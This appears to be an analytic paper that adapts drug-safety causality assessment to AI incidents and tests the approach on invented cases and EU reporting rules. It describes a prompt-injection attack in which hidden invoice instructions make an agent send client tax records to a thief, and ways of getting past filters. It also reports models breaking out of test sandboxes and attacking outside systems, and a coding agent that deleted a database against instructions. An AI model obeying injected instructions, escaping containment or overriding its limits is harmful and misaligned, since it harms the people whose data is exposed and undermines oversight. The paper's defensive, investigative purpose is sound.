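# Attributing AI Incidents to Failed Safeguards with Causality Assessment from Drug Safety

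## The question and its background in drug safety

Causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely it is that a particular drug caused a patient's illness. Drug safety specialists have developed written scales for these judgements since the 1970s. People who investigate harm from artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. An AI system usually has several safeguards, and when it harms someone, at least one of them appears to have failed. Investigators have to decide which ones failed and whether that affected the outcome. No comparable scale appears to have been published for this purpose.

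An invented case shows what such a judgement involves. A hardware shop runs a chatbot on its website with three safeguards. The developer trained the underlying model to decline requests for dangerous instructions. An output filter scores every reply for danger, blocks those with high scores and flags borderline ones. An employee reads the flagged conversations. A customer asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the chatbot recommends pouring a second cleaning product on top of the first. The customer does so, breathes in fumes from the reaction and spends two nights in hospital. According to the logs, the filter gave the reply a low score, so it neither blocked nor flagged the reply, and the employee never saw the conversation.

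Suppose the investigator suspects the filter. Whether it failed depends on what the shop installed it to catch. If that was household hazards, the low score is a failure. If it was insults and sexual content, the filter worked as designed, and the shop had no safeguard against bad advice on chemicals.

The filter's failure to block the reply may not have caused the injury. The customer may have poured in the second product before the reply arrived, or may have been following a video that gave the same tip. In either case, blocking the reply would not have prevented the injury. The refusal training also failed, since the model produced the advice, so the filter is not the only safeguard whose failure could have caused the injury.

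Whether the filter was inadequate is a separate question from whether it caused the injury. If the shop's standard allows a filter to miss one dangerous reply in a hundred, a filter that exactly meets the standard will still let through about 100 of every 10,000 dangerous replies, and the customer may have received one of those. A filter can therefore cause an injury by failing even when it is as good as anyone required it to be. It is also possible for a very poor filter to have had no part in a particular injury.

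### Incidents and safeguards

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This definition follows *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that drafts common policy standards. "Use" includes misuse, and "harm" covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda use "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, including near misses.

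Other definitions cover different events, as a comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced models, includes one type of event that doesn't require anyone to be hurt: a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The European Commission's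 draft guidance on the AI Act (2025) acknowledges that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident".

Causality assessment suits the narrower definition because it starts from a harm and works backwards. Near misses are still useful as evidence of how often a safeguard fails and which other safeguard prevented harm when it did. There is little such evidence at present. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, whereas mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

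A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The main kinds, most of which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), act at different points:

- Refusal training alters the model itself, so that it declines certain requests.
- Filters are separate programs that check what users send in or what the model sends out, and block what they classify as dangerous.
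- Permission limits restrict what a system can do, for example by cutting off a model under test from the internet.
- Staged access restricts who can use a system, typically by opening it to a small group first.
- Monitoring searches the records of use for signs of harm, often with slower and more thorough checks than a filter can run while a user waits.
- Human review puts a person in the process, either to approve an action or to read conversations that an automated check has marked.

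The suspected safeguard is the one whose failure an investigator is assessing as a cause. In the shop's case it is the output filter.

### Adverse events and adverse drug reactions

Drug safety specialists distinguish adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse event is any harm that occurs after someone takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse drug reaction is an adverse event that the drug caused. If a woman starts taking a blood pressure tablet and breaks her wrist in a fall three days later, the fracture is an adverse event. It is also an adverse drug reaction if the tablet caused the fall, perhaps by making her dizzy when she stood up, but not if she fell only because she slipped on ice.

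The distinction lets a doctor record the event immediately, with no theory of its cause, and leave the causal judgement to someone with more information. AI investigators have no settled pair of terms for safeguards, so readers can easily mistake an incident report that mentions a bypassed filter for a finding that the filter was to blame. The customer's injury followed the filter's failure just as the fracture followed the tablet, and in both cases the cause has not been established. The parallel is inexact because a drug does harm by acting on the body, whereas a safeguard contributes to harm by failing to stop something else.

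Specialists also distinguish the cause of one patient's illness from the risk that a drug poses to a population. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people who take a drug suffer a liver injury within a year, compared with 1 in 10,000 similar people who do not. The drug then accounts for at least two of every three liver injuries among its users. More generally, if a drug multiplies the rate of an illness by R, it accounts for at least (R − 1)/R of the users' cases. An epidemiologist can establish this minimum without knowing which patients the drug injured.

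A doctor with a single patient needs to know whether the drug caused that patient's injury. The population figure of two-thirds is a reasonable starting estimate, but the details of the case can change it greatly. If the injury began before the patient took the first tablet, the drug did not cause it. If the injury subsided when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient took it again, the drug very probably caused it.

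The same gap exists for safeguards. A developer can measure a filter's miss rate by sending 10,000 dangerous requests to a model and counting how many harmful replies get past the filter. That rate describes the filter over many attempts, and it is not enough to establish whether a particular miss put a particular customer in hospital.

Regulators need judgements about single cases partly because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare reactions. If a drug causes a reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people given the drug in a trial will have it (0.9999^3000). Doctors discover such reactions one patient at a time, after the drug is on sale. Governments began collecting doctors' reports systematically after thalidomide, a sedative withdrawn from 1961 onwards, caused severe birth defects. Britain's Yellow Card scheme started in 1964, and the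 World Health Organization began pooling national reports in 1968.

The reports that arrived were only suspicions that a drug had caused harm. Experts had to separate real reactions from coincidences, and those who relied on experience alone often disagreed about the same patient. Researchers responded by writing down fixed questions and categories, and two of the resulting tools, the Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC system, are still widely used.

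AI developers are in a comparable position when they release a model, since tests before release cannot reveal every failure that will occur in use. Wei and Heim included pharmaceuticals among nine American industries whose reporting systems they studied for lessons. They found that a reporting system can be used to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, but that few systems do both, because the prospect of a fine deters candid reporting. A rating of how likely it is that a safeguard's failure caused an injury could serve either aim, since an engineer would use it to decide what to repair and a regulator might use it to decide whom to penalise.

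### The reporting duty in the European Union

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a provider whose general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" now has to report any serious incident, along with its response, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. Those with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures could have large effects across the EU.

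Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and which was published on 10 July 2025. In Measure 9.2 of its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list nine items of information that a provider should report. Point 8 is a root cause analysis, in which the provider has to describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". "Mitigations" here covers the safeguards described above, along with security measures and internal governance.

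The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

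The initial report covers only points 1 to 7, so the root cause analysis can come later. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, which means until it has adopted corrective measures. The final report, with all nine points, is due within 60 days after resolution. The provider therefore has no fixed date by which it must determine which safeguard failed, and it may well choose its repairs before it has finished explaining the failure. Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident, and they expect providers to keep records beforehand.

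The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models fall into the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign is still subject to Article 55 and has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

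The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about particular incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked outside organisations. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, what effects they had in the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and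 safety practices.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which cites Bloomberg's coverage. It is unclear whether the Act covers these events. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

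These rules offer providers little guidance on how to judge causation in the root cause analyses they have to write. Under the Code, a provider must report once it establishes a causal link between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The reporting measures do not grade that likelihood, and the phrase concerns the model's role in the harm, not that of any safeguard. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, the Commission's draft guidance on a separate reporting duty does address causation, using a but-for test for direct causes.

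The OECD's own template for incident reports is broader and less technical. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) reduced 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes to 29, seven of which are mandatory. The framework includes a taxonomy of the possible links between an AI system and an incident, but leaves detailed information about causes and mitigations to additional guidelines that particular regions may want to write. It is not designed to grade how likely it is that one safeguard's failure caused the harm, so a provider that lists every failed safeguard still has no agreed way to express that likelihood.

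## What it means for a failed safeguard to cause an incident

Before rating how likely it is that a safeguard's failure caused an incident, an investigator needs to know what that claim means. With drugs the meaning is usually clear. An overdose of paracetamol, for example, produces a toxic by-product that kills liver cells, and a pathologist can trace the damage. The hardware shop's filter only failed to block a reply, and did nothing comparable to the customer's lungs.

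### Causation by omission

Philosophers call this causation by omission, meaning that one thing happens because another did not. Some of them doubt that it is causation at all, since an event that never took place cannot push or poison anything. Jonathan Schaffer has replied that many undisputed causes work through an absence. Pulling a trigger, for example, fires a gun by moving a catch that was holding back a spring. Some drugs also do harm in this way. A drug that suppresses the immune system can cause pneumonia by removing the defence that would have stopped the bacteria, and doctors readily call the infection an adverse drug reaction. A failed filter is more like the suppressed immune system than the paracetamol.

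The standard difficulty with counting omissions as causes is that there are too many of them. The customer would have escaped injury if the filter had worked, but also if the manufacturer of the drain cleaner had phoned that morning with a warning, or if a neighbour had come round and opened the windows. If everything that would have prevented the harm but didn't happen counts as a cause, the list of causes is endless. Sarah McGrath's *Causation by Omission* (2005) illustrates the problem with a plant that dies because Barry, who had promised to water it, did not. Carlos, who lives in Australia, did not water it either, and the plant would also have survived if he had.

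McGrath answers that only absences that depart from what is normal are causes. *Absence and Abnormality*, a later philosophical paper, simplifies the proposal to two conditions. An absence causes an effect if the effect would not have occurred without the absence and the missing thing is a normal preventer of that effect. "Normal" here covers what ought to happen as well as what usually happens. Barry's watering is therefore a normal preventer of the plant's death because of the promise, while Carlos's is not.

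Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, reach a similar result through psychology. They suggest that people judge causes by considering how things could have gone differently, and that norms affect which alternatives seem relevant. In one experiment, by Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. She would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, yet participants were much more inclined to agree that the professor had caused the problem.

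Besides statistical norms and moral or legal rules, Hitchcock and Knobe include norms of proper functioning, which concern how a part of an organism or a machine should work. These norms suit safeguards well. If the shop installed its filter to catch household hazards, the filter was not working as it should when it gave the low score. The manufacturer did not violate any norm by staying silent that morning.

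One objection is that causation then depends on rules that people can change. Suppose two shops use the same chatbot and the same filter, and a customer of each suffers the same injury after the same reply. The first shop's documentation lists household chemicals as something the filter must catch, and the second's does not. If the documentation sets the norm, the filter's miss caused the first customer's injury but not the second's, although the physical events were identical. A company could reduce its causal role by promising less in its documentation. Some philosophers conclude that norms influence only how people talk about causes and whom they blame, and that the causal facts are the same in both cases.

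Legal theorists also disagree about whether the law should treat omissions as causes. Andrew Simester holds that an omission can cause an outcome. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Stark (2025) argues that this view needs a fuller explanation of why the law should treat omissions as causes rather than treat a failure to prevent harm as a separate ground of responsibility. Simester also holds that one party's failure to prevent an outcome cannot relieve another party of causal responsibility for it. If that is right, a thief who tricks a chatbot remains a cause of the theft no matter how many filters failed.

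Investigators can avoid much of this disagreement by using norms only to list which safeguards to suspect. The list should contain the measures that were supposed to prevent this kind of harm, including any that the law or an industry standard required but the company never installed. In the second shop, the missing check for household chemicals belongs on the list if an outside standard required one, regardless of the shop's own documentation. Whether each item made a difference is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on how strict the standard is.

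### Three safeguards in series

The usual way to answer that factual question is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. For a failed safeguard, the investigator asks whether the harm would still have occurred if the safeguard had worked.

Suppose the shop starts requiring an employee to approve every reply before the customer sees it. A dangerous reply now has to get past three safeguards in series: the model's refusal training, the output filter and the employee. All three fail, and a customer follows the advice and is injured. The customer would never have seen that advice if the model had declined to answer, the filter had blocked the reply or the employee had rejected it. Each failure therefore passes the but-for test, and the test gives no reason to single out any of them.

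Differences in quality between the safeguards don't change this. Suppose the refusal training fails on one dangerous request in 10, the filter misses half of the dangerous replies that reach it, and the employee approves one in 100 of those that remain. One dangerous request in 2,000 then gets past all three (1/10 × 1/2 × 1/100). The filter is by far the weakest of the three, but in each incident its failure was as necessary to the harm as the employee's. Improving the filter also wouldn't help more than improving either of the others by the same proportion, since cutting any one of the three rates tenfold lowers the total to one in 20,000. Whether the filter is good enough depends on the standard set for it, which is a separate matter from causation.

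People tend to single out one cause anyway. In the experiment with the pens, two actions were also both necessary, and participants favoured the one that broke a rule as the cause. Other experiments suggest that people also favour the later of two similar actions in a chain. Investigators may therefore be inclined to name an employee who approved a dangerous reply against written instructions, because the employee was the last safeguard and broke a rule, even though the two automated safeguards contributed in the same way.

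Safeguards are in series in this sense only if each had its own chance to stop the harm. In the shop's original arrangement, the employee did not fail at anything, because the filter had not flagged the dangerous reply and the employee never saw it. The filter's failure removed two protections at once, because a filter that had detected the danger could have either blocked the reply or sent it to a person. An investigator who lists "filter failed" and "human review failed" as separate findings would count one failure twice.

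### Two open routes to the same harm

The but-for test works badly when harm can happen in more than one way. In a hypothetical case, an accountancy firm gives an AI agent access to its clients' files, and a thief sends the firm an invoice containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends a client's tax records to the thief twice, once as an email attachment and once as an upload to a website. The firm had set permission limits against emailing unknown addresses and uploading to unknown sites, but both limits failed.

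If the email limit had worked, the thief would still have received the records through the website, and if the upload limit had worked, by email. Neither failure passes the but-for test, so an investigator who relied on that test would have to report that neither caused the theft. That conclusion is hard to accept because the theft would have been impossible if both limits had worked.

This pattern also arises in legal cases where two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. American courts have generally not let the people who started the fires escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have been enough.

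The simplest way to fix the test is to apply it to groups of safeguards as well as to single ones. The email and upload limits pass it together, since the thief would have received nothing if both had worked. The model's training to ignore hidden instructions passes it alone, because it would have blocked both routes if it had worked. The firm could therefore have prevented the theft by improving that training or by repairing both limits, but not by repairing only one limit.

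### Sufficient sets of conditions

Philosophers and epidemiologists describe such cases more generally. J. L. Mackie proposed in *Causes and Conditions* (1965) that what people call a cause is typically an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Mackie's example is a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit alone was not sufficient to burn the house down, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, but without the short circuit the others would not have been. The whole set was unnecessary because the house could have burned down in some other way. The absence of the sprinkler is also an INUS condition, so Mackie's example includes a missing safeguard.

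In the shop's incident, one sufficient set contains the customer's question, the three failures and the customer's decision to follow the advice. Each failure is a necessary part of that set. The accountancy firm's incident has two sufficient sets. Both contain the hidden instructions and the agent's obedience to them, but one also contains the failure of the email limit and the other the failure of the upload limit. Each limit's failure is a necessary part of its set, so both failures are INUS conditions, although neither passes the but-for test.

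Mackie counted an INUS condition as the cause of a particular event only if no other sufficient set of conditions, without that one, was fully present at the time. This requirement rules out both limits again. The legal scholar Richard Wright later defended a version for the courts that drops the requirement. His version counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. An investigator who wants to count both limits as causes needs Wright's version.

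The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced a similar model to medicine in *Causes* (1976). He defined a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and called each condition in the set a component cause. Epidemiologists usually draw each sufficient cause as a pie with the component causes as slices. Removing any one slice prevents all the cases that the pie would have produced.

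The shares of disease attributable to different causes therefore need not add up to 100%. For example, children with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition, suffer brain damage if they eat a normal diet, because they cannot break down an amino acid found in most protein. All of this damage is attributable to each of its two causes, the gene and the diet. Similarly, if 100 injuries at the shop each required all three safeguards to fail, repairing any one safeguard would have prevented all 100. Each failure's share is then 100%, and the three shares add up to 300%.

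With parallel routes, the shares can add up to less than 100%. Suppose thieves steal 100 files from firms with the same two faulty limits: 60 by email alone, 30 by upload alone and 10 by both. Working email limits would have prevented 60 thefts, and working upload limits 30. Preventing the other 10 would have required repairing both limits, so those thefts are attributable to neither limit alone. These figures assume that no thief would have switched to the other route.

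### Degree of responsibility

Rothman's model and Wright's version of Mackie's include both limits among the causes, but they don't distinguish a limit whose repair would have prevented the theft from one whose repair would have made no difference alone. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern supplied a measure that does in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define a factor's degree of responsibility as

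1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. A factor is decisive if the harm passes the but-for test with respect to it. Factors that are not causes at all have a degree of zero.

Chockler and Halpern explain the idea with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

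Each failure among the shop's three safeguards in series is already decisive, so no other change is needed. That makes k = 0 and gives each a degree of 1/(0 + 1) = 1. At the accountancy firm, the failure of the email limit becomes decisive once the upload limit works. That is one change, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The upload limit has a degree of 1/2 for the same reason. The training that should have made the agent ignore the hidden instructions has a degree of 1, since its failure is decisive without any other change.

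These numbers are not shares of blame, since shares would add up to 1 and the three at the shop add up to 3. Repairing the email limit would have had no effect without a second repair, so its degree of 1/2 does not mean that the repair would have halved the harm.

The measure also makes each failed limit appear less responsible the more carelessly a firm protects its files. If the firm had left 20 routes open and the agent had used all of them, each failed limit would have a degree of 1/20. An investigator can correct for this by reporting the number of open routes and testing the limits as a group. Another weakness is that the measure counts every change equally, however far-fetched. An upload limit that had no realistic prospect of working adds one to k, just as a limit that nearly worked does.

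Incomplete records can make k uncertain. Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty by averaging over the possible situations, weighted by probability. They call the result the degree of blame and use the probabilities that the responsible person would have assigned before acting. An investigator can calculate the same average using probabilities based on the evidence instead. If there is a 70% chance that the upload reached the thief and a 30% chance that the website was out of service, the email limit's expected degree is 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

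### The attacker who would have switched

The case is harder when the agent used only one route but another was available. Suppose the hidden instructions told the agent to email the tax records and to upload them only if the email failed. The email arrived, so the agent never tried the website. The upload limit was faulty, as before.

The failure of the email limit does not pass the but-for test, because the agent would have uploaded the records if the email had not gone through. Yet the records left the firm only by email. If the availability of another route means that the email limit's failure did not cause the theft, a firm with two faulty limits can more easily deny causation than a firm with one.

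The simple count of changes doesn't distinguish the route that delivered the records from the unused one. If the investigator considers only whether each limit worked, each limit has a degree of 1/2, the same as when the agent used both routes.

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation for cases like this, and Chockler and Halpern's measure builds on it. The definition lets an investigator hold some of the actual facts fixed while changing others. Here, nothing left by upload. With that fact held fixed, a working email limit would have prevented the theft, so the email limit's failure is a cause. The upload limit's failure is not, because no upload took place. Holding a fact at its actual value does not count as a change, so k is 0 for the email limit and its degree rises from 1/2 to 1, while the upload limit's degree falls to 0.

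| Incident | Safeguard | Would it have prevented the harm by working alone? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, three safeguards in series | Each of the three | Yes | 1 |
| Firm, both routes used | Training against hidden instructions | Yes | 1 |
| Firm, both routes used | Email limit, upload limit | No | 1/2 each |
| Firm, email used and upload in reserve | Email limit | No | 1/2, or 1 if the model records which route was used |
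| Firm, email used and upload in reserve | Upload limit | No | 1/2, or 0 if the model records which route was used |

The degree of responsibility therefore depends on which facts the investigator includes in the model, so two careful investigators could get different numbers from the same logs. The more detailed model seems better here because it distinguishes the email limit, which let the records out, from the upload limit, which was never tested. But a firm that used it to choose repairs would fix only the email limit, because its degree was 1, and would lose the records by upload next time. A useful report would state which route the thief used and, separately, whether closing it would have changed the outcome.

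The second of these is often a guess about what a person would have done. In this example the investigator doesn't have to guess, because the instructions named the reserve route and are available to read. A human attacker who has disappeared leaves no such record, and the firm has an interest in describing that attacker as determined and resourceful.

### The causal tests now in use

The European Union and the AI Incident Database both use forms of the but-for test, but they apply it to AI systems rather than to individual safeguards.

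*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, law enforcement and many medical devices. The threshold for reporting is deliberately lower than proof. A provider has to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", or, if someone has died, as soon as it suspects one.

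The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* uses a but-for test for the causal link. A malfunction or other incident counts as a cause if the harm would otherwise not have happened "in its concrete form". The test does not require certainty, only that the harm would have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to occur. This wording is unclear because an outcome can be reasonably likely without being more probable than not.

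The choice of threshold can decide a case. Return to the shop's original arrangement, and suppose that a filter working as intended would have given the dangerous reply a borderline score. The employee would then have received the conversation for review, with perhaps a 40% chance of reaching the customer in time. On a "more probable" standard, the filter's failure did not cause the injury. On a "reasonably likely" standard, it arguably did. If a working filter would have given a high score and blocked the reply, the failure probably meets both standards. The investigator therefore has to specify what the safeguard would have done if it had worked. (The shop's chatbot is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so this only illustrates the test.)

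The phrase "in its concrete form" matters in the case of the attacker who would have switched routes. Closing the email route would not have prevented the loss of the tax records, but it would have prevented their loss by email that afternoon, so the email limit's failure is a cause under the more concrete description. But a very precise description admits too many causes. If the harm is the theft at that exact time, a slow internet connection that delayed the email by a minute would also be a cause. The draft doesn't settle how concrete the description should be.

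The draft counts indirect causation. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Both contribute by omission, the system by not raising an alarm and the doctor by not making the diagnosis. The doctor's failure does not remove the system from the causal chain, which fits Simester's view that one party's failure to prevent harm cannot relieve another.

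The draft limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Whether an incident counts will therefore often depend on what the provider should have expected. Hidden instructions in documents are a well-known attack, so a provider could hardly call the theft at the accountancy firm unforeseeable. An entirely new kind of attack might fall outside the limit even if the system's failure was necessary to the harm.

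The draft's definition of a malfunction also depends on a norm. A system malfunctions if it does not perform as intended, or if it performs below the level the provider stated in its technical documentation. As in McGrath's proposal, which failures are candidates depends on a standard, and the same objection applies. A provider that states a lower level of performance has fewer malfunctions to report. The duty to report also covers incidents, which the draft does not strictly distinguish from malfunctions, and this partly solves the problem.

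But-for questions are easier to answer if the system has not changed since the harm occurred. During an investigation, Article 73 requires providers to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates to the components involved and changes to log files. A provider that wants to repair a faulty filter immediately may therefore have to notify the authorities first.

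The guidance is not final, as far as public records show. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a survey from the end of July, covers new guidance on risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but no final guidance on Article 73.

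The duty will also take practical effect later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, does not list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones, so the article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty seems to have no systems to cover. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also describes the high-risk reporting regime as not yet in effect. Systems on the market before those dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

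Some of the eventual reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these will come from providers that the Office alone supervises, such as companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. A separate reporting duty under Article 55, for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, is already in force, but the draft guidance expressly excludes it. Providers that must already report therefore have no official but-for test, though they are free to use the one in the draft guidance.

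Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an event does not qualify for inclusion if the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The guide lists a failed detection as an example of an omission. The system does not have to be the only cause or the main one. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors that "implicated" does not mean that anyone has proved a technical defect, and the database records public allegations without judging every factual claim.

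This test compares what happened with what would have happened if the AI system had played no part. A test for a safeguard has to compare it with what would have happened if the AI system had been present and the safeguard had worked. The two tests can give different results. Without its AI agent, the accountancy firm would not have lost the tax records in a similar way, so the theft qualifies for the database. But neither a working email limit nor a working upload limit would have saved the records on its own.

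The database is also a poor source on how often safeguards succeed. It includes near harms, but only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. If the shop's filter had blocked the advice about drain cleaner, the database would normally not have included the event, even though the refusal training had failed.

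## When a failure shows that a safeguard is inadequate

A safeguard is inadequate if its miss rate is too high or its coverage too narrow to meet the standard set for it. Coverage is the range of situations in which the safeguard operates at all. A single failure may reveal a defect that will recur in every similar case, or it may be an expected miss. To tell which, an investigator needs to know how the safeguard failed and how the incident came to light.

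### Five kinds of failure

Incident reports often record only that a safeguard "failed". For the hardware shop whose chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice about drain cleaner, "failed" could mean any of five findings.

If the shop had no output filter, there is no miss rate to assess, and the only question is whether it should have had one. If a standard required a filter, the shop fell short of the standard before anyone was hurt, and an inspector could have found this out then. The same reasoning applies if the shop installed its filter only to catch insults.

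Alternatively, the shop had a suitable filter that never examined the reply, perhaps because it ran only on conversations in English and the customer wrote in Polish. The filter was present but not triggered. Tests in English would not reveal this gap, even if they showed an excellent miss rate. One incident is enough to prove the gap exists, because the filter will not run on the next Polish conversation either. Whether the gap makes the filter inadequate depends on whether the standard covers customers who write in Polish.

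Someone may have circumvented the filter deliberately, for example by getting the chatbot to use code words for the chemicals. Whether this shows that the filter is inadequate depends on how much effort it took. If anyone could copy the trick from a web forum, the filter is inadequate against people who want to get past it, but if the trick took a team of experts several weeks, the filter may still meet a reasonable standard. Once the experts publish their method, the same filter can become inadequate, because its miss rate among people who use the method may be close to 100%.

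Suppose the filter crashed, and the shop had configured the chatbot to send replies unchecked whenever that happened. The crash is poor evidence of how well the filter recognises danger, but the investigator should ask how often it crashes and why the chatbot kept answering. Even if the crash was a rare accident, the configuration is a lasting defect that one incident can expose.

Finally, the filter may have worked as specified but given the harmful reply a score just under the threshold for blocking, and so let it through. Every filter with a threshold does this occasionally, because a lower threshold would block more harmless replies. We learn the least about a filter's adequacy from a single failure of this kind.

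Public records seldom allow readers to tell these findings apart. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Its records have fields for the safeguards in place and whether they were bypassed, but so few sources supplied this information that the paper's statistics leave it out. In one record, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. One reader could conclude that the agent overrode a safeguard, and another that the company had none, because an instruction does not restrict an agent's permissions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, counts only the failure closest to the harm in each incident, even if others contributed. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the public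 databases also lack the activity logs and system details needed to find causes.

### The standard for adequacy

An investigator can judge whether a safeguard is adequate by the developer's claims about it, by common practice or by the severity of the harm. The same safeguard may meet one of these standards and fail another.

The developer's claim is the easiest to test. If a developer promises that its filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous attempts, anyone with enough data can check. But if the developer promises nothing, there is no claim to test the filter against.

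Judging a safeguard by common practice, meaning what similar companies do, avoids that problem. This works best when a safeguard is absent, because it is easier to find out whether competitors have a filter than how often their filters miss. However, a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

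A standard based on severity starts with how much harm is tolerable. Suppose a filter faces 20,000 dangerous attempts a year and misses 1 in 1,000, and one in ten misses leads to an injury. A company might accept the resulting two injuries a year if they are mild skin rashes, but not if they are deaths. For the most serious harms, the tolerable miss rate may be too low to verify. If a filter misses nothing in n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a miss.

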